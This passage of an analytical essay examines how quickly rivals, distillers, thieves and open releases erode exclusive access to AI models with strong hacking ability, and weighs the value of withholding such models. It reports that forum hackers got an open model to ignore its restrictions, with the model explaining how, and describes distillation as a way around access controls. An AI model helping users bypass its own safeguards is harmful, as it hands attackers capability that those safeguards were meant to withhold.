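Rivals can develop the same capability themselves, sometimes without aiming for it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further training. In the model's published description, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected and that scores on exploitation tests more than doubled from GLM-5.2. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. Nearly every AI company wants a model that programs well, so many are likely to reach this capability in time.

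A second route is *distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not its weights, so a model that only 50 organisations can use is much harder to distil than one that anybody can buy access to.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Blocking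 distillation could make exclusivity last considerably longer if the official is right, but it would help less if the other two are, because the companies would still have their own research.

When a request looks like distillation, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's other safeguards should also keep a distiller from getting most answers about hacking. But a distiller could still collect its answers to ordinary programming questions, and hacking ability seems to develop from programming ability.

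Theft would give an attacker the whole model at once, without the safeguards the developer runs around it. A government that stole the weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and Commey notes that well-resourced groups can also buy access through intermediaries. The delay between closed and open models is therefore closer to an upper limit on how long such groups have to wait. It is a better estimate of the wait for opportunists who can neither steal a model nor buy access this way.

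The last route is deliberate release. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and published the weights about two weeks later. By contrast, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the most capable hacking models. At the baseline rates in Commey's model, a two-week window gives defenders only about a 9% chance of having protection in place before attackers get the capability. American policy has so far done little about this route. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly excludes open ones.

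### What people have done with released models

If nonrivalry makes released models dangerous, we would expect unconnected attackers to use the same model. Public evidence of this is limited. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions, and that some had gotten the model itself to explain how. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

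Neither report counts the attackers or establishes that several groups carried out attacks with the same model. The forum discussion shows interest, and the attack on Taiwan is a single case. EternalBlue, which is not an AI model, is a much clearer example of one leaked tool used by several hostile groups.

Defenders have used the same models. The open model GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the break-in of July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. The AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. One successful investigation after a break-in does not show whether defenders can adapt as quickly as attackers.

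The lack of documented misuse is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone can document it. Zhang notes that developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded weights. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with a hosted model and 100 with an open one. If the hosted model's developer detects half of the attacks made with it, and investigators trace 2% of the other 100 to the open model, the public record will show 50 attacks with the hosted model and two with the open one.

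Licences do not solve this problem either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention reports that the Chinese military had used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. They also warn against taking the lack of a catastrophe so far as a sign that open models are safe. The most dangerous models are only months old, and victims may take longer than that to discover an intrusion, let alone identify the model used.

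### What a few months are worth

Suppose a developer withholds a model and an equivalent open one appears L months later. Let h be the monthly harm that an open release would have done, and b the monthly benefit it would have brought to honest users beyond what controlled access already gives them. Let R be the value of repairs that defenders complete only because they had a head start. Withholding is then worth

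L(h − b) + R.

If h is $300 million and b is $200 million, withholding for two years is worth $2.4 billion before counting any repairs, and withholding for six months is worth $600 million. A short delay makes withholding less valuable, but also less costly when the benefits of release exceed the harm, because honest users do not have to wait long. If b were $400 million instead, withholding for six months would cost $600 million, but it would still be worthwhile if the head start led to repairs worth $1 billion.

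How much R can grow in a few months depends on how fast people make and install fixes. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the first day, the software's maker takes 100 days to fix it, and users then take 63 days on average to install the fix. If attackers get an equivalent model after four months, about 30% of computers will have the fix. If they get it after seven months, about 83% will. AISI's estimated range lies between four and seven months, so a difference of three months could decide whether most users are protected.

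Faster repairs can make up for a shorter lead. If the maker needed only 30 days, about 77% of computers would have the fix after four months. Some makers have become much faster with a model's help. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that after getting access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Anthropic said in June that the main difficulty was now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

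For a model that helps people make viruses, R would be small, because six months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

AI also makes it easier for attackers to work backwards from a software fix to the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise, but Mythos Preview built complete attacks from eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. Attackers with GLM-5.3 can now do something similar with Firefox. The Firefox attacks relied on the delay between a fix's code becoming public and the fix reaching users, so makers of open-source software can reduce the danger by sending out fixes as soon as the code is public.
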